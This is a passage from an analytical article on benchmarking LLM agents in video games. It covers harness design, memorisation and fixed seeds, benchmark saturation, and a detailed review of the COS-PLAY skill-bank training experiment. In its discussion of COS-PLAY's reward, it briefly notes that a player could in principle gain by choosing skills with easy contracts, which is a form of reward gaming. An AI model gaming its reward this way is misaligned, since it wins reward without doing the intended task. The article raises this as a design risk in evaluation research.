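Team size also matters, especially after an accident. One Gemini player drowned while carrying all twelve of the eyes needed to open the portal. A teammate 8 metres away received the exact location of the items and the time they would vanish, and collected them with two and a half minutes to spare. Astra played alone, so no teammate could recover the equipment it lost. Four players also do more in an hour than one. The Gemini team's 27 hours amounted to about 109 player-hours, which is much closer to Astra's 141.

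The third difference is the model itself, and two single runs cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences. The Gemini run was on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Even so, the players died 605 times, 22% of their programs ended in an error, and the fight in the dragon's dimension took nearly 14 hours. With a little less luck or a shorter time limit, this run could have failed too.

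Faldor and colleagues mention another attempt, a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon on Normal difficulty by calling 37 high-level Minecraft tools. An agent with suitable tools therefore doesn't need a team or the Easy setting to succeed. This makes the interface a plausible reason for Astra's failure, but Opus 5 is a third model with a third harness, so its success doesn't show that the interface was the cause.

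A full comparison of two models, two team sizes and two interfaces would need several runs of each of the eight combinations. A smaller first step would be to have Astra play alone through Mineflayer under otherwise identical conditions. If it then finished regularly, the interface would account for much of its difficulty in the Vals test. So far, the Gemini run shows that a team of agents can finish Minecraft with Mineflayer, and the Astra run shows that one model failed once with ordinary controls.

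### When the agent builds its own harness

The NetHack win in September complicates the question because nobody gave the model a finished harness. Kenny, the blogger behind the project, had first tried the usual approach of building one himself. His January 2026 post, *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?*, describes that harness and how several models struggled with the game. At the time, he was convinced that a language model would win only if someone carefully handcrafted its interface.

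For the September attempts, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness. Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness gave the model the terminal's text with some added structure and let it send key presses in batches without blindly repeating them. Helper programs handled tedious tasks, and the model kept its memory in files rather than in one long conversation. Astra came close to winning on its first attempt and won on its third.

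Astra could also consult reference material, including the game's source code. The source doesn't reveal the map of a particular dungeon, but it does contain the exact rules for every monster and item, so an agent that can read it doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. Many human players also consult guides, so this doesn't disqualify the win. But the run tested whether Astra could apply the rules under pressure, not whether it could work them out.

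Both the model and the harness changed between Kenny's two attempts, so we can't tell from his results whether Astra would have won with the harness he built in January. Either way, the change since 2024 is large. The best single run from that period listed on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached dungeon level 3.

There is a case for counting harness-building as part of the skill being tested. In most long tasks outside games, nobody prepares a perfect interface, and a capable worker makes tools as needed. These tools can also be skills in the sense used here, which is procedures that an agent stores and calls again. The Gemini players kept 42 helper functions available between programs. Nineteen minutes into the run, one player warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and a helper function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs written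 by all four players. A counter that stopped leftover code from earlier programs appeared in 1,519 programs, more than half of the total. Supplying these functions in advance would have hidden some of the clearest reuse in the run.

The objection is that a model can build tools instead of doing the task itself. In *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, Murphy (2026) distinguishes three arrangements: the model chooses each action, it writes a program that chooses them, or the model and its program act together. If the program plays perfectly, the model has shown that it can program well, but it may not be planning at all while the program runs. Astra did something similar when ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3 with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it execute code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict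 patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its human tests had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

Harness-building should count toward an agent's result when the claim is about what the agent can achieve from a stated starting point, but not when it is about a narrower ability, such as planning moves without external tools. When harness-building counts, the total should include the time and tokens spent on it, as well as anything the agent learned in failed attempts.

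An experimenter could also measure the two contributions separately by having Astra and an older model each play NetHack with both Kenny's January harness and the one Astra wrote. If the older model did nearly as well as Astra in Astra's harness, most of the improvement would come from the tools, and Astra's main contribution would be building them. If Astra also did well in the January harness, better play would be the more likely explanation.

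### Switching parts of the harness on and off

*Lmgame Bench* makes this kind of comparison routine. Hu and colleagues built a harness with separate modules that an experimenter can turn on or off. In grid games, the perception module reads the board from the game's own data and gives the model a table of objects and positions, such as a box at (2,3). The memory module supplies recent states and actions, and written reflections on what went wrong.

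Many models could hardly play without the harness. Among models that accept images, 40% of runs without it failed to beat random play. With the harness, 86.7% of runs beat random play. In Candy Crush, where random play scored 117 on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 126 without the harness and 484 with it, while GPT-4o went from 59 to 147. The harness widened the gap between the two models from 67 points to 337, which made the difference easier to distinguish from chance.

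Testing each module separately shows where a model's difficulty lies. These are average scores over three runs:

| Game and model | No modules | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Sokoban, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
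| 2048, o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| 2048, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| 2048, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

In Sokoban, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably scored low in the first column mostly because they misread the picture, rather than because they planned badly. Their scores rose four- to sixfold in the perception column, where they had the board as text. GPT-4o scored zero even with both modules, so it had a different problem.

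In 2048, the memory module raised GPT-4o's score by more than half, but only from well below random to roughly random. Random moves score about 100 on the same scale. Hu and colleagues also used another model, o3, to write the reflections, so part of a weaker model's gain may come from o3's advice. A test of whether a model learns from its own mistakes would need that model to write the reflections itself.

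More help from the harness does not always raise the score. In Super Mario Bros., the full harness raised GPT-4o's average from 1,028 to 2,047 but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 1,540 to 1,268, with large variation between runs. Hu and colleagues found that the wording of even carefully prepared prompts could change scores by more than the ordinary variation between runs. Optimizing the prompts automatically reduced these differences by 34% to 64% in games such as 2048.

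### A common framework for Pokémon

Switchable modules don't make results comparable when every group builds its own harness. In 2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in 406 hours and GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps. The runs used different harnesses and were measured in different units, so we can't tell from them which model played better. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) aims to make such results comparable.

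Their framework describes every system along five dimensions: the information it receives about the game, its tools, its memory, its feedback and any fine-tuning of the model. The shared task is to play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, with 15 milestones along the way. The environment supplies images and some facts about the player's team, but not the state of puzzles, moving obstacles or items, so the agent still has to look at the screen.

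The organisers then held the harness fixed and changed the model. Their own harness includes a pathfinding tool and separate sub-agents for battles, puzzles and checking progress. With it, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The average human player needed 1 hour 22 minutes. Since all the models had the same tools, the gap between Gemini and Claude comes from the models, or from how well each suits that harness.

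Speed also matters at the interface, because the game keeps running while the model computes its next action. A slow model loses time even when it chooses good actions. In the competition that accompanied the benchmark, the team Deepest finished in 649 actions but came fifth by time. The winning team, Heatz, took 1,608 actions and finished in 40 minutes. Its player was a small neural network that had learned from scripts written by a language model and could act much faster than a large model.

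Changing the harness had an even larger effect than changing the model. Karten and colleagues report that frontier models made effectively no progress without a harness. With general coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, the models lost track of what they had already done in the game. Karten and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that tasks like this seem to need a different architecture from coding work.

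Later results make that conclusion look too strong. The agents that finished Minecraft in October were general-purpose coding agents using their normal software development tools, although Mineflayer meant they didn't have to read images. Models also need less help with Pokémon now. Anthropic presented a vision-only Pokémon run when it launched Claude Fable 5, and qingze, who replicated the run, found that Anthropic had removed the separate critic model and visual hints used in earlier versions of the harness. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), three models reached the first badge of Pokémon Blue. A completion score would have rated them equally, but Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140, against about 40,435 for the human record.

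### Minimal harness or best harness?

People who prefer a minimal harness want the result to reflect the model alone. Phan and colleagues give the language models playing their text adventures no external tools, arguing that this allows a more direct and accurate assessment of the models. A shared, simple interface also prevents a company from raising its rank through months of engineering, and it limits how much human knowledge contributes to the score. If a programmer writes a rule that makes the agent heal before a boss fight, the agent's survival is weak evidence of its own judgement.

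But even a minimal harness can favour some models over others. Discarding hidden reasoning disadvantages models trained to rely on it, and sending screenshots favours models with good vision. People who prefer the best available harness point out that users will not work under such restrictions. Testing Astra with its usual context management shows more about what an agent could accomplish in practice than testing it without.

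Nobody knows when they have found the best harness. Developers may spend a year refining the setup for one model and an afternoon on another. In Kenny's case, models still struggled with a harness that had taken months of human effort, and a newer model then built one that worked.

Success with very little help from the harness is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure may be caused by the harness, as the Sokoban results with screenshots showed. With an excellent harness, failure is better evidence that the model lacks something, but success doesn't show how much the harness contributed. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score on its leaderboard and labels them clearly, which seems the best policy for a benchmark.

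An experiment on skill reuse can use either kind of harness, provided the harness is identical with and without the skill bank. The choice still affects how much the skill bank helps. If a pathfinding tool already handles every journey, a stored navigation skill adds nothing. If the agent can see only its last two moves, a skill bank may help simply by reminding the agent what it was doing. Repeating the comparison with a second harness with better memory would show whether the benefit comes from the skills or from the reminder.

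## Memorised games, fixed worlds and scores that reach the ceiling

An agent can win a game without the ability the experimenter wants to measure. Its training data may have included the solution, or the game may unfold the same way every time, so a fixed list of actions wins. A well-chosen harness does not prevent either problem, and each needs its own test.

### Worlds that repeat exactly

The Arcade Learning Environment originally had no randomness, so the same joystick actions always produced the same game. An agent could get a high score by memorising a sequence of actions and playing it back without looking at the screen. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduces a software framework for reinforcement learning, gives the Brute as an example of such an agent.

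Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to address this. On each step, the game has some chance, usually 25%, of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence switches from one action to another 20 times, the chance that every switch happens on time is $0.75^{20} \approx 0.003$. After one late switch, the rest of the sequence may no longer fit the situation, whereas an agent that watches the screen can adjust.

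According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), sticky actions drastically affected a method that exploited the repetition but did not hurt the Deep Q-Network, which had learned a more robust way to play. In *Dopamine*, however, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both the Deep Q-Network and a stronger method called Rainbow, though Rainbow still outscored the Deep Q-Network.

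Sticky actions disturb a game's timing but don't change its layout. The first key in Montezuma's Revenge is always in the same place, so an agent can learn where it is and correct for an occasional late jump. Experimenters have to change the layout to test whether the agent can handle one it has never seen.

Many games make this easy through procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from rules and random numbers. The seed determines those numbers. In Slay the Spire 2, the seed is a string of ten characters from an alphabet of 34, which allows about two quadrillion seeds. With the seed fixed, the game depends only on what the player does.

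An experimenter comparing an agent's results on old and new seeds can get a useful baseline by recording the actions from a winning game on an old seed and replaying them on the new ones. The replay shows how well a player that ignores the screen would do. An agent that has only memorised its old games should score about as badly as the replay.

*Orak* (2025), a benchmark of LLM agents in video games, instead uses a single seed for every run of the original Slay the Spire, for consistency and reproducibility. Every model faces the same map, and a model that plays once without notes has no chance to memorise it. But the models might rank differently on another map, and an agent that kept notes between runs could record which enemies were coming.

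Test seeds can also give misleading results when an experimenter uses them to choose between agents. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, trained small neural networks to play the sequel. They kept the test seeds out of training and never reported a network's result on the seeds they had used to select it. After some extra training, the network for one character, the Ironclad, went from 26 wins to 41 on the 256 seeds used for selection, but on 1,024 new seeds it won 121 games and the older version won 128. The network for another character, the Regent, seemed to improve from 118 wins to 148 in 1,024 games, but on 2,048 further seeds the old version won 251 and the new one 252. Neither network had trained on any of these seeds, so the false gains came from selecting the best-looking results.

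An agent can even exploit a fixed world within a single game. In the original Slay the Spire, a player who quits during a fight and continues later returns to the start of that fight with the same random outcomes, and so learns which cards are about to come up. A program that can read the seed has a much larger advantage, because it can work out what will happen later in the game. *AlphaDefect* therefore distinguishes agents that can read the seed from agents that see only what a human player sees. Its own system is of the second kind, and it reshuffles the hidden cards in each simulation when it searches ahead. The developers still found and fixed one leak of hidden information in the search.

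Another limit of new seeds is that they rearrange familiar parts. In May 2026, the database that Cheng and colleagues used listed 576 cards, 293 relics (items with lasting effects) and 115 monsters for Slay the Spire 2. *AlphaDefect* hid the identities of cards, relics and enemies from its Ironclad network and continued training. The network won none of 1,000 games, while a control that kept the identities won 57.3%. Good results on new seeds show that an agent can handle new combinations of cards it knows, but they are weak evidence of how it would play with cards it has never seen.

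### Games the model has read about

Changing the seed does little to offset what a model has already read about a game, because advice from a strategy guide applies to every map. The usual test is to vary how much the model is told about the game and see how its score changes.

In TextQuests, Phan and colleagues have each model play each of 25 Infocom adventures twice, once with the official hints and once without. If the hints raise the score, the model lacked some knowledge that it could use. If both scores are equally low, the model probably has trouble acting on the advice. If both are high, the model may have worked out the puzzles, or it may have remembered a walkthrough, since solutions to these old games are easy to find online. Comparing scores with and without hints can't distinguish between these two explanations.

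Some of the failures Phan and colleagues described in August 2025 had little to do with missing knowledge. In Wishbringer, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just taken, which were still in the prompt. In Zork I, models misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. Every leading model also had trouble with the game's notorious maze, so if they had read the solution, they could not use it.

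Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextAtari*, vary the information in more ways. Their harness reads the positions of objects and the score from the memory of 23 Atari games and turns them into sentences. The model then plays under one of four conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives | What a change in score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A summary of the game, its goals and legal actions, plus a description of each new state | (the baseline) |
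| Obscured | The same, but words such as "ghost" and "ball" in the state descriptions become "item" | The model relies on what familiar words imply |
| Manual | The basic text plus a rules summary of up to 300 tokens | The model did not know the rules |
| Reference | The basic text plus about 400 tokens of expert play | The model needed an example |

Li and colleagues tested three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with three prompting styles and five seeds per game. They found large gaps between these agents and human players. The evaluation took about 820,000 A100 GPU minutes, or roughly a year and a half on a single GPU. To limit computation, they stopped each run after 1,000 steps, although they designed the benchmark for up to 100,000. The experiment therefore compares sources of knowledge over short stretches of play, with models far weaker than today's.

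The obscured condition is also an incomplete disguise, because the opening summary stays the same and a model can still recognise the game and recall what it has read. Replacing every important noun with "item" also removes information that a player needs. A model that can't tell a ghost from a fruit may play worse even if it has never heard of Ms. Pac-Man. A better version would disguise the summary too and give each kind of object its own invented name, such as "blicket" for every ghost and "dax" for every fruit. Any remaining drop in score would then be easier to attribute to lost associations.

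### Knowing the facts and acting on them

A model's score on a game may be informative even when the model has read everything about that game. *BALROG* tested language models in 2024 on six environments, from a simple grid world called BabyAI to NetHack. The models did fairly well on the easier games and very badly on NetHack, and they did worse when they also received images. Paglieri and his co-authors described a "knowing-doing gap": models have relevant knowledge but fail to use it when they play.

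An experimenter can measure this gap by asking the model about a situation and then creating that situation in the game. Suppose the model correctly answers that a certain potion cures poison. The experimenter starts twenty games in which the character is poisoned and carries that potion, and counts how often the agent drinks it in time. If it does so in eight, the other twelve failures can't be explained by not knowing what the potion does. The agent may have overlooked the potion in a long inventory, or failed to notice that its character was poisoned.

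GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win, less than two years after *BALROG*, suggests this gap has narrowed a lot. New facts about the game are unlikely to explain such a large change, although Astra's access to the source code probably helped.

### Disguised, obscure and new games

Disguising a game is easy, but it stops a model from using ordinary knowledge as well as what it memorised about the game. A person who sees a key and a locked door knows what to try. If the game calls them a "dax" and a "wug", both the person and the model have to find out by experiment. A fair comparison with people would have them play the disguised version too.

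Another option is to use a game that few people have written about. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, prefers somewhat obscure games for testing whether models learn with practice, because the models are less likely to know them from training. This advantage may not last if the benchmark becomes popular and people start writing about the game.

A recently released game offers similar protection for a while. Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark has models play Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old, and its sequel, released in March 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra, playing each game at its hardest setting, won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. They take this as a sign that the models' success in the original did not come only from prior knowledge.

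The comparison is hard to interpret because the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. The best human players win an estimated 95% of games in the sequel and 85% in the original. Astra's win rate was 37% of theirs in the sequel and 20% in the original, which makes it look better in the sequel. But the best players' odds of winning (wins divided by losses) were about 35 times Astra's in the sequel and 28 times in the original, which makes Astra look slightly worse in the sequel. So we can't tell from these figures how much prior reading helped.

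SpireClimb also lets models consult the game's wiki while they play the sequel, so they can look up cards they have not read about. Chen and Xie got a very different result without the wiki. They gave Astra a text description of the game, including what each visible card does, and let it keep a strategic note of up to 1,200 characters. Astra lost all 11 games at the hardest setting, although it reached the final bosses in five of them. An agent with a true win rate of 35% would lose 11 games in a row less than 1% of the time, so the difference is probably not due to luck.

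The missing wiki, the short memory and the text interface are all possible causes. In a less formal check, Astra also lost all eight games it played from screenshots with the wiki available. It played all eight as the Defect, a character with which Chen and Xie's own networks won about half as often as with the Ironclad. Chen and Xie recorded neither the seeds nor the screenshots, and left these games out of their statistics.

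New content in a familiar game might give a cleaner test. Slay the Spire 2 recently gained a sixth character, the Fool. An experimenter could compare how well a language model plays the Fool and an older character, the Ironclad, on the same version, and do the same with an agent trained from scratch on both. *AlphaDefect* reports win rates for such an agent of 62.2% with the Fool and 67.9% with the Ironclad. If the language model showed a much larger gap, text about the Ironclad in its training data would be a plausible reason.

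Generated test material can stay useful longer than any single release. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* contains 100 positions that a program created using the chess engine Stockfish. Each has one best move, and none appears in any other source. A model therefore can't recall the answer, but it can still use what it has read about chess. Removing the advantage of that prior knowledge requires games with new rules, such as those built for ARC-AGI-3.

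Some researchers may object to removing prior knowledge at all, since people also bring it to games. An expert who wins at Slay the Spire has usually played for hundreds of hours and read a good deal of advice, so it would be odd to treat a model's reading as cheating.

I think the objection is right when the claim is that an agent plays well. A company wants the accountant it hires to have studied accounting. The objection fails when the claim is that the agent learned something during the experiment, because the knowledge was there before the experiment. Even then, the experimenter doesn't always have to remove that knowledge, because when an agent with a skill bank is compared to one without, both were trained on the same guides.

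A skill bank's benefit can still be hidden if the model's prior knowledge is already enough to solve the tasks. Voyager, for example, succeeded at nearly all of its unfamiliar tasks without its skill library.

### When a game no longer separates agents

A benchmark is saturated when the systems tested score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen quickly. When Ou and Chen (2026) published the first SpireClimb results in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* in October, leading models were winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting. Months earlier, such models could barely beat the game. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to perfect, on one harness, in eight months.

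The cost of saturation shows up in the number of games an experiment needs. Suppose a skill bank doubles an agent's odds of winning. The formula for comparing two win rates gives these sample sizes, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement:

| Win rate without the skill bank | Win rate with it | Games needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 17% | 29% | about 190 |
| 50% | 67% | about 130 |
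| 96% | 98% | about 1,140 |

Games that are far too hard or far too easy are equally uninformative, so experiments work best when the agent wins roughly half the time.

Slay the Spire lets an experimenter look for such a setting because it has a series of difficulty levels, called Ascensions, each of which adds a handicap to those before it. At the original game's hardest level, according to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its games and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. The rules, the controls and most of the cards stay the same across levels, so the experimenter can keep the harness and move up a level when agents improve. If a game has only one difficulty, an experimenter whose agents reach the ceiling has to find another game, build a new harness and test human players again.

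Chen and Xie's results show how much the levels of the sequel differ. The table gives win rates for their networks, which choose each move without looking ahead. The last column compares the networks' average with the results reported for Spire Mentor, an agent that simulates thousands of continuations before each move in a fight.

| Ascension level | Ironclad | Average of five characters | Spire Mentor's lead, in points |
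|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 80.2% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 88.3% | 71.5% | 4.8 |
| 8 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 7.8 |
| 9 | 39.3% | 22.8% | 6.2 |
| 10 | 15.6% | 8.1% | 5.9 |

A harder setting can separate agents only if everything else about the test is the same. At level 0, the two systems look equally good. The apparent advantage for searching ahead at higher levels comes from a comparison that mixes game versions and seeds, and Spire Mentor's level 10 results also came from a version with a bug that made the game easier. When Chen and Xie ran both systems in the same software on the same 2,000 games at level 10, Spire Mentor won 8.8% and their networks won 8.2%.

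The levels don't all measure quite the same ability either. Level 10 of the sequel adds a second final boss immediately after the first, so a player has to save health and potions for it. Extra training at that level made the Ironclad network better at levels 8 and 10 but slightly worse at level 0, where its wins fell from 479 to 460 out of 512 games. An experimenter who switches to a higher level partway through a study should rerun the earlier agents there, since their old scores won't show how they would do.

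Difficulty ladders also have a top level, and some bots already win there. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reports that a bot using Astra and Python repeatedly beat the hardest difficulty of Balatro, another card game. An engine by a developer known as 8e9f won 90 of 100 games with the Ironclad at the highest difficulty of the original Slay the Spire. 8e9f says in *Amber Eye* that the engine started with almost no knowledge of the game and played about 13.8 million games over a month on a desktop computer.

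The original game's difficulty levels leave that engine little room to improve, but language models still win only about a fifth of their games there. In the sequel, the *AlphaDefect* networks win 62% to 77% of games at level 10 without searching ahead, compared with 11% to 20% in games uploaded by players of all skill levels. The sequel's developers have since added a Dread mode with further handicaps, which experimenters can use when level 10 becomes too easy.

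## An experiment in training a player and its skill bank together

COS-PLAY changes both the player and its skill bank, whereas Voyager's library grew while its model stayed the same, and GiGPO trained a model that had no library. In COS-PLAY, a player uses the current skill bank in its games, a second agent uses the recorded games to improve the bank, and training then updates both agents. This is called co-evolution, because the player and the bank each shape the data the other learns from. Wu and colleagues justify this approach by arguing that a bank is useful only if the player can follow its skills, and that the player in turn depends on the skills available to it.

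### How the player uses a skill

The player keeps an active skill and an intention, which is a short phrase such as "take Serbia". On each step it does three things:

1. It retrieves a skill from the bank, or keeps the active one if that is still working.
2. It updates its intention to fit the observation and the skill.
3. It chooses an action.

In symbols,

$$\tilde{s}_t = \pi^{\text{skill}}(o_t, \mathcal{B}), \qquad z_t = \pi^{\text{int}}(o_t, \tilde{s}_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi^{\text{act}}(\cdot \mid o_t, z_t, \tilde{s}_t).$$

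Here $o_t$ is the observation, $\mathcal{B}$ is the bank, $\tilde{s}_t$ is the skill, $z_t$ is the intention and $a_t$ is the action. The player looks for a new skill when its intention changes sharply, because this suggests that one subtask has ended and another has begun.

### From a game of Diplomacy to a skill

In Diplomacy, seven European powers negotiate and fight over supply centres, which support their armies and fleets. Wu and colleagues follow one 20-step game, played as Austria, through the four stages of the skill-bank agent's work.

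The agent starts by looking for places to cut the game. It describes each position with predicates, which are short facts such as "Serbia is open", and scores each step for signs that the player has started something new. Step 5 scores 0.83 because the player's intention changed from scouting to taking Serbia, and Serbia had just become open. Step 10 scores 0.76 because the reward fell and Turkey attacked Bulgaria. The agent discards step 3 as a candidate because only the wording of the intention changed.

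Next, the agent labels the segments by comparing the changes in each segment with the expected effects of the skills already in the bank, then having the language model re-rank the best matches.

| Steps | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Explore | 0.87 |
| 5–9 | Set up | 0.82 |
| 10–16 | Defend | 0.79 |
| 17–19 | New skill | none |

(The published example doesn't explain the cut at step 17, which is missing from its list of candidates.)

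The third stage learns a contract for each skill, a list of the state changes that the skill should bring about. For Explore, the agent collects 28 segments with that label and keeps the changes that occur in most of them. The player usually learns about its neighbours' borders and intentions. In 5 segments it also moves a fleet into the Adriatic, which is too rare to keep. The contract holds in 26 of the 28 segments, a pass rate of 0.93, so it goes into the bank.

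A high pass rate shows that these changes usually accompany the skill, but not that the skill causes them. Almost any five opening moves in Diplomacy would reveal something about the neighbours. To test for a causal effect, the agent would have to compare Explore with other openings. The contract also records only that the player has formed a view of its neighbours' intentions, and that view may be wrong.

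*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also compares contracts with results. If an episode satisfies a skill's contract but fails the task, the contract may be too loose. If an episode breaks the contract but succeeds, the contract may be too strict. The system then proposes a revision and accepts it only if the new contract predicts the outcomes of stored episodes at least as well as the old one. The paper acknowledges that these mismatches don't establish which skill caused a success or failure.

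In the last stage, COS-PLAY's skill-bank agent revises the bank. After the Austrian game, it adds a clause about Galicia to Explore, merges two overlapping skills for attacking the Balkans into Set up, and retires Scatter Units, a skill the player never used. The unlabelled steps 17–19 go into a buffer with similar segments, and once the buffer holds 12 such segments, the agent creates a new skill for negotiation. It can also split a skill that has become too broad. Over all of Diplomacy training, the agent discovered 121 skills and removed 53 redundant ones, which kept the active bank at roughly 55 to 70 skills.

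### Five adapters and their rewards

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on GPT-5.4's games and used the result as the starting point for both agents. They then added five LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that can be trained without changing the rest of the model. They trained all five with GRPO, giving each its own task and reward.

| Adapter | Job | What earns a high reward |
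|---|---|---|
| Action | Chooses each move | Points in the game, progress on the active skill's contract, few changes of skill |
| Retrieval | Chooses the skill | Points earned while the skill is active, speed, a completed contract, preconditions that hold |
| Segmentation | Divides and labels rollouts | Confident labels that assign high-reward segments to existing skills, with partial credit for "new skill" |
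| Contract | Lists a skill's effects | Short, specific contracts that match the observed changes, including in segments held back for testing |
| Curator | Approves changes to the bank | Decisions that match the measured quality of a skill and cite evidence, with a bonus for promising new skills |

The action adapter's reward on each step is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + 0.1\, r_t^{\text{follow}} + r_t^{\text{cost}}.$$

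The first term is the game's own reward. The second gives a small bonus when a predicate in the active skill's contract becomes true, a larger one when the whole contract is satisfied, and a small penalty for a step without progress. The third penalizes switching skills, which the player did too often early in training.

The bank therefore influences the player both by adding advice to the prompt and by setting the contracts that determine which moves earn a bonus. The bonus gives the player some feedback in games where points are rare. But unlike some shaping rewards, it is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, so a player could in principle gain from choosing skills with easy contracts. The bonus's weight of 0.1 limits this risk.

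Joint training is evidently not enough by itself to improve a player. The separate adapters also matter. In Candy Crush, COS-PLAY averaged 649 points with all five adapters. With only two, one for the player and one for the skill-bank agent, it averaged 503, slightly less than the 520 that Qwen3-8B scored without training.

### The results

Wu and colleagues tested the finished system on 16 games in each single-player environment. In the multiplayer environments, it played 10 games per role or power against copies of GPT-5.4. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

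| Player | 2048 | Tetris | Candy Crush | Super Mario Bros. | Avalon (wins) | Diplomacy (centres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1,127 ± 150 | 458 ± 204 | 533 ± 25 | 752 ± 36 | 65% ± 14 | 4.70 ± 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 813 ± 144 | 373 ± 158 | 334 ± 59 | 437 ± 86 | 42% ± 13 | 2.72 ± 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 945 ± 135 | 444 ± 183 | 329 ± 24 | 400 ± 53 | 40% ± 13 | 3.16 ± 0.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,030 ± 122 | 358 ± 140 | 334 ± 41 | 969 ± 175 | 40% ± 13 | 2.46 ± 0.25 |
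| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 131 ± 103 | 32 ± 9 | 520 ± 38 | 836 ± 162 | 30% ± 10 | 2.64 ± 0.18 |
| COS-PLAY | 1,589 ± 192 | 511 ± 200 | 649 ± 39 | 949 ± 153 | 39% ± 9 | 2.96 ± 0.20 |

The paper's headline result is that COS-PLAY outscored GPT-5.4 by an average of 25.1% in single-player games. This is the mean of its gains of 41% in 2048, 12% in Tetris, 22% in Candy Crush and 26% in Super Mario Bros. Averaging the raw scores first would give 29%, because scores in 2048 are the largest. The comparison is with GPT-5.4 alone, although the abstract describes the gain as an improvement over four frontier models. GPT-OSS-120B slightly outscored COS-PLAY in Super Mario Bros.

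The evidence for the four gains varies in strength. If we combine the two intervals for each game, COS-PLAY's lead is 462 ± 244 points in 2048, 116 ± 46 in Candy Crush and 197 ± 157 in Super Mario Bros., and all three intervals exclude zero. In Tetris the lead is 53 ± 285, so the data are consistent with a large loss as well as a large gain. These intervals cover only chance variation from one playthrough to the next, and a second training run might produce a better or worse player.

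The frontier models had no training on these games, whereas COS-PLAY had learned from GPT-5.4's games and then from 56 to 160 of its own in each single-player environment. The comparison shows that a small model with some practice can beat a much larger one without it, which is useful to anyone who needs a player that is inexpensive to run. Testing whether co-evolution helped requires comparing COS-PLAY with other trained versions of Qwen3-8B. Even before training, Qwen3-8B nearly matched GPT-5.4 in Candy Crush and outscored it by 11% in Super Mario Bros. COS-PLAY's improvement over its starting model in Super Mario Bros. is 113 ± 223 points, which is too uncertain to attribute to training.

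In the multiplayer games, which have longer delays and hidden information, the gains are modest. COS-PLAY's win rate in Avalon was 9 points above the untrained model's, with a margin of error of about 14 points. In Diplomacy, it averaged about a third of a supply centre more than the untrained model. The seven powers start with 22 centres, or 3.14 each, so COS-PLAY on average finished with slightly fewer than it started with. GPT-5.4's much higher average of 4.70 comes from games against itself, and seven identical players would average 4.86 once they had captured all 34 centres, regardless of skill.

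Rewards rose during training in the single-player games but stayed flat in Avalon and Diplomacy. Wu and colleagues attribute this to self-play, in which every opponent improves along with the player. But they also say that the training opponents were GPT-5-mini, which does not learn. If that is right, the flat rewards suggest that the player improved little against them.

### Did training together make the difference?

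The ablations are a more direct test of this question. Each row gives the average score of one version of the Qwen3-8B player. "First bank" means the skill bank after the first round of co-evolution.

| Player and bank | 2048 | Tetris | Candy Crush | Super Mario Bros. | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no bank | 131 | 32 | 520 | 836 | 380 |
| Fine-tuned, no bank | 517 | 28 | 356 | 737 | 410 |
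| Fine-tuned, first bank | 386 | 36 | 570 | 872 | 466 |
| Fine-tuned, final bank | 65 | 24 | 554 | 794 | 360 |
| GRPO, no bank | 510 | 97 | 163 | 669 | 360 |
| GRPO, first bank | 152 | 94 | 354 | 621 | 305 |
| COS-PLAY, final bank | 1,589 | 511 | 649 | 949 | 924 |

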